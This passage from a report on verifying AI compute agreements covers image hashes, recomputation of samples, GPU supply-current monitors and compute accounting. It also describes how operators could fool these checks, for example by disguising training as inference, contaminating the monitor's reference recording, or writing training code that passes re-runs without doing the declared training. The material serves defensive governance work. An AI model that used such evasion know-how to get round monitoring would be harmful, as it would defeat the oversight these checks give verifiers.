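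An image digest is useful even when the verifier doesn't trust the server. If the operator hands over the digest before the job and produces the image when asked, the verifier can run that image on a machine it trusts. If the digest is false, the results usually won't match the hashes from the taps. Because this check relies on rerunning the computation, nobody has to trust the operator's TPM.

NVIDIA's closed libraries are less of an obstacle here than for reproducible builds, because the verifier only has to run them. As with rebuilds, the parties would have to keep a copy of every image.

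The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a GPU's intermediate results, and tested it on a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small language model. But an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating a GPU takes about 10,000 times as much computing as the original run. A sample that would probably expose a misreporting rate of 0.1% has about 3,000 passes through the model. Emulating them would take as much computing as 30 million ordinary passes, or about a week of work for a server that does 50 passes a second.

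For training, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier re-run the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the example job saves a checkpoint every three hours for 30 days, it has 240 stretches, and re-running 12 of them takes 5% of the original job's computation. If the operator falsified 24 stretches, a random sample of 12 would have about a 73% chance of catching at least one. But if the operator joined the records of two different jobs, only the stretch at the join would be wrong, and random sampling would probably miss it. To catch this, the verifier would need tests that take less computation, so that it can check every stretch.

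A matching result shows that the declared software can produce the declared output, but not that the server did nothing else at the same time. A program that does the same arithmetic and also copies data elsewhere would still produce a matching result.

Re-running the code does not replace reading it. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could write training code that produces the declared weights without doing the declared training. Such code would pass every re-run, because the verifier would be running the same deceptive code. A reviewer who reads the scripts might notice the deception, and the hash then shows that the code the verifier re-runs is the code that was reviewed.

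### Evidence from the power supply

A GPU's supply current varies with the work it does, and a verifier can measure that current with a coil clamped around the power cable. GPUs also report their own power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that software under the operator's control reads those figures and could forge them or replay old ones.

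Researchers recorded 930 five-second samples of current on one NVIDIA H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The main sign of training was a brief, noticeable drop in current at the end of each step. The drop occurs when the GPU updates the weights, because memory speed limits that work.

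Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its examples. It still caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and 48% to 88%, depending on the model, under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip at each weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after finding the weakness, so a new disguise might be harder to detect. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

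Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 and fitted a model only to the work the operator had declared, which was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. The model flags anything that looks different, so it needed no examples of prohibited work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

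These results depend on the *reference*, the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found two kinds of failure:

- When he left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU idled. The verifier would notice this at once.
- When he added training to the part of the reference that sets the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the hardest kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms. About 5% was enough. The verifier would see a quiet monitor and conclude that all was well.

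A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. In the second case, however, the monitor missed disguised training even though ordinary training still set off the alarm, so the test has to use training that closely resembles the declared work.

Code measurement could help protect the reference recording. The parties could make it during a supervised run of a closed job, with the image and the GPU kernels fixed in advance. The verifier would then have reasons beyond the operator's word to believe that no training ran during the recording. If the image digest later changed, the verifier would know that the recording might be out of date. Kimpson didn't test software updates, but a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, so even small changes may matter.

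False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed training. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 110 alarms an hour, each of which might need an explanation. This estimate is rough because the GPU was running inference for less than half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. A service with many models and changing demand would need a far larger reference.

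An alarm also means only that the GPU did something the operator hadn't declared. Non-AI work and a training run that discarded all its updates, and so changed no model, both set off the monitor almost constantly. The inspector still has to find out what ran, and the saved scripts and images are an obvious place to start.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

An agreement might require an operator to run only approved software, to do only a certain type of work, or to stay below an amount of computation. The evidence supports these claims unequally:

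| Evidence | Only approved software ran | Type of work | Amount of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes of files and images | Yes, if the hardware is trustworthy and the policy covers every route for code | Only if the software can do just one thing | No |
| Workload certificates | Yes, if secure boot holds | Yes, if somebody solves the checking of obscured code | Yes, if the chips log their own GPU-hours |
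| Recomputation of samples | Partly, since the declared software must reproduce the results | Yes, for the declared work | Only for the declared work |
| Supply current | No | Yes, while the reference is sound | Roughly |

Signed hashes are the most direct evidence for the first claim. Of the other rows, only the last does not rely on the operator's software at all. A current probe can't distinguish an approved version of PyTorch from one with a small forbidden change if both put the same load on the GPU.

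Physical evidence of whether a cluster is training or serving models has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the operator's computers. Training and serving also draw current differently, but both can use the same copy of PyTorch, so its hash doesn't distinguish them. If the parties must choose one kind of evidence for a cluster that should only serve models, a current probe looks more promising than an IMA log, provided that larger tests confirm the results from a single GPU.

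To check how much computation was done, the verifier needs a total for the whole cluster. In what Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*, the verifier estimates this total from the number of chips, their hours and their power use, then checks whether the declared jobs explain nearly all of it. Knowing the exact software helps because the verifier can run the declared code and time it. If an operator claims that a job needed 30 days, but the same image takes 25 days on the same hardware, the operator has to explain the difference. Kimpson reports that, in related work with Baker and Graham, letting the verifier re-run the declared jobs put a much tighter limit on how much computation could be hidden.

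If the verifier's estimate for the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs over 30 days is accurate to 5%, the operator could hide 36,000 GPU-hours. The larger job in the Axolotl comparison would take about 14 times as much, so the accounting would expose a second run of that job. But 36,000 GPU-hours is enough for about 100,000 of the small fine-tuning jobs. The accounting is therefore accurate enough to enforce a limit on large training runs, but a ban on fine-tuning would have to rely on approved software, sampled records and the current probe.

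None of this evidence covers clusters that the verifier doesn't know about. For those, Baker and colleagues turn to tracking chips from the factory onwards, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.
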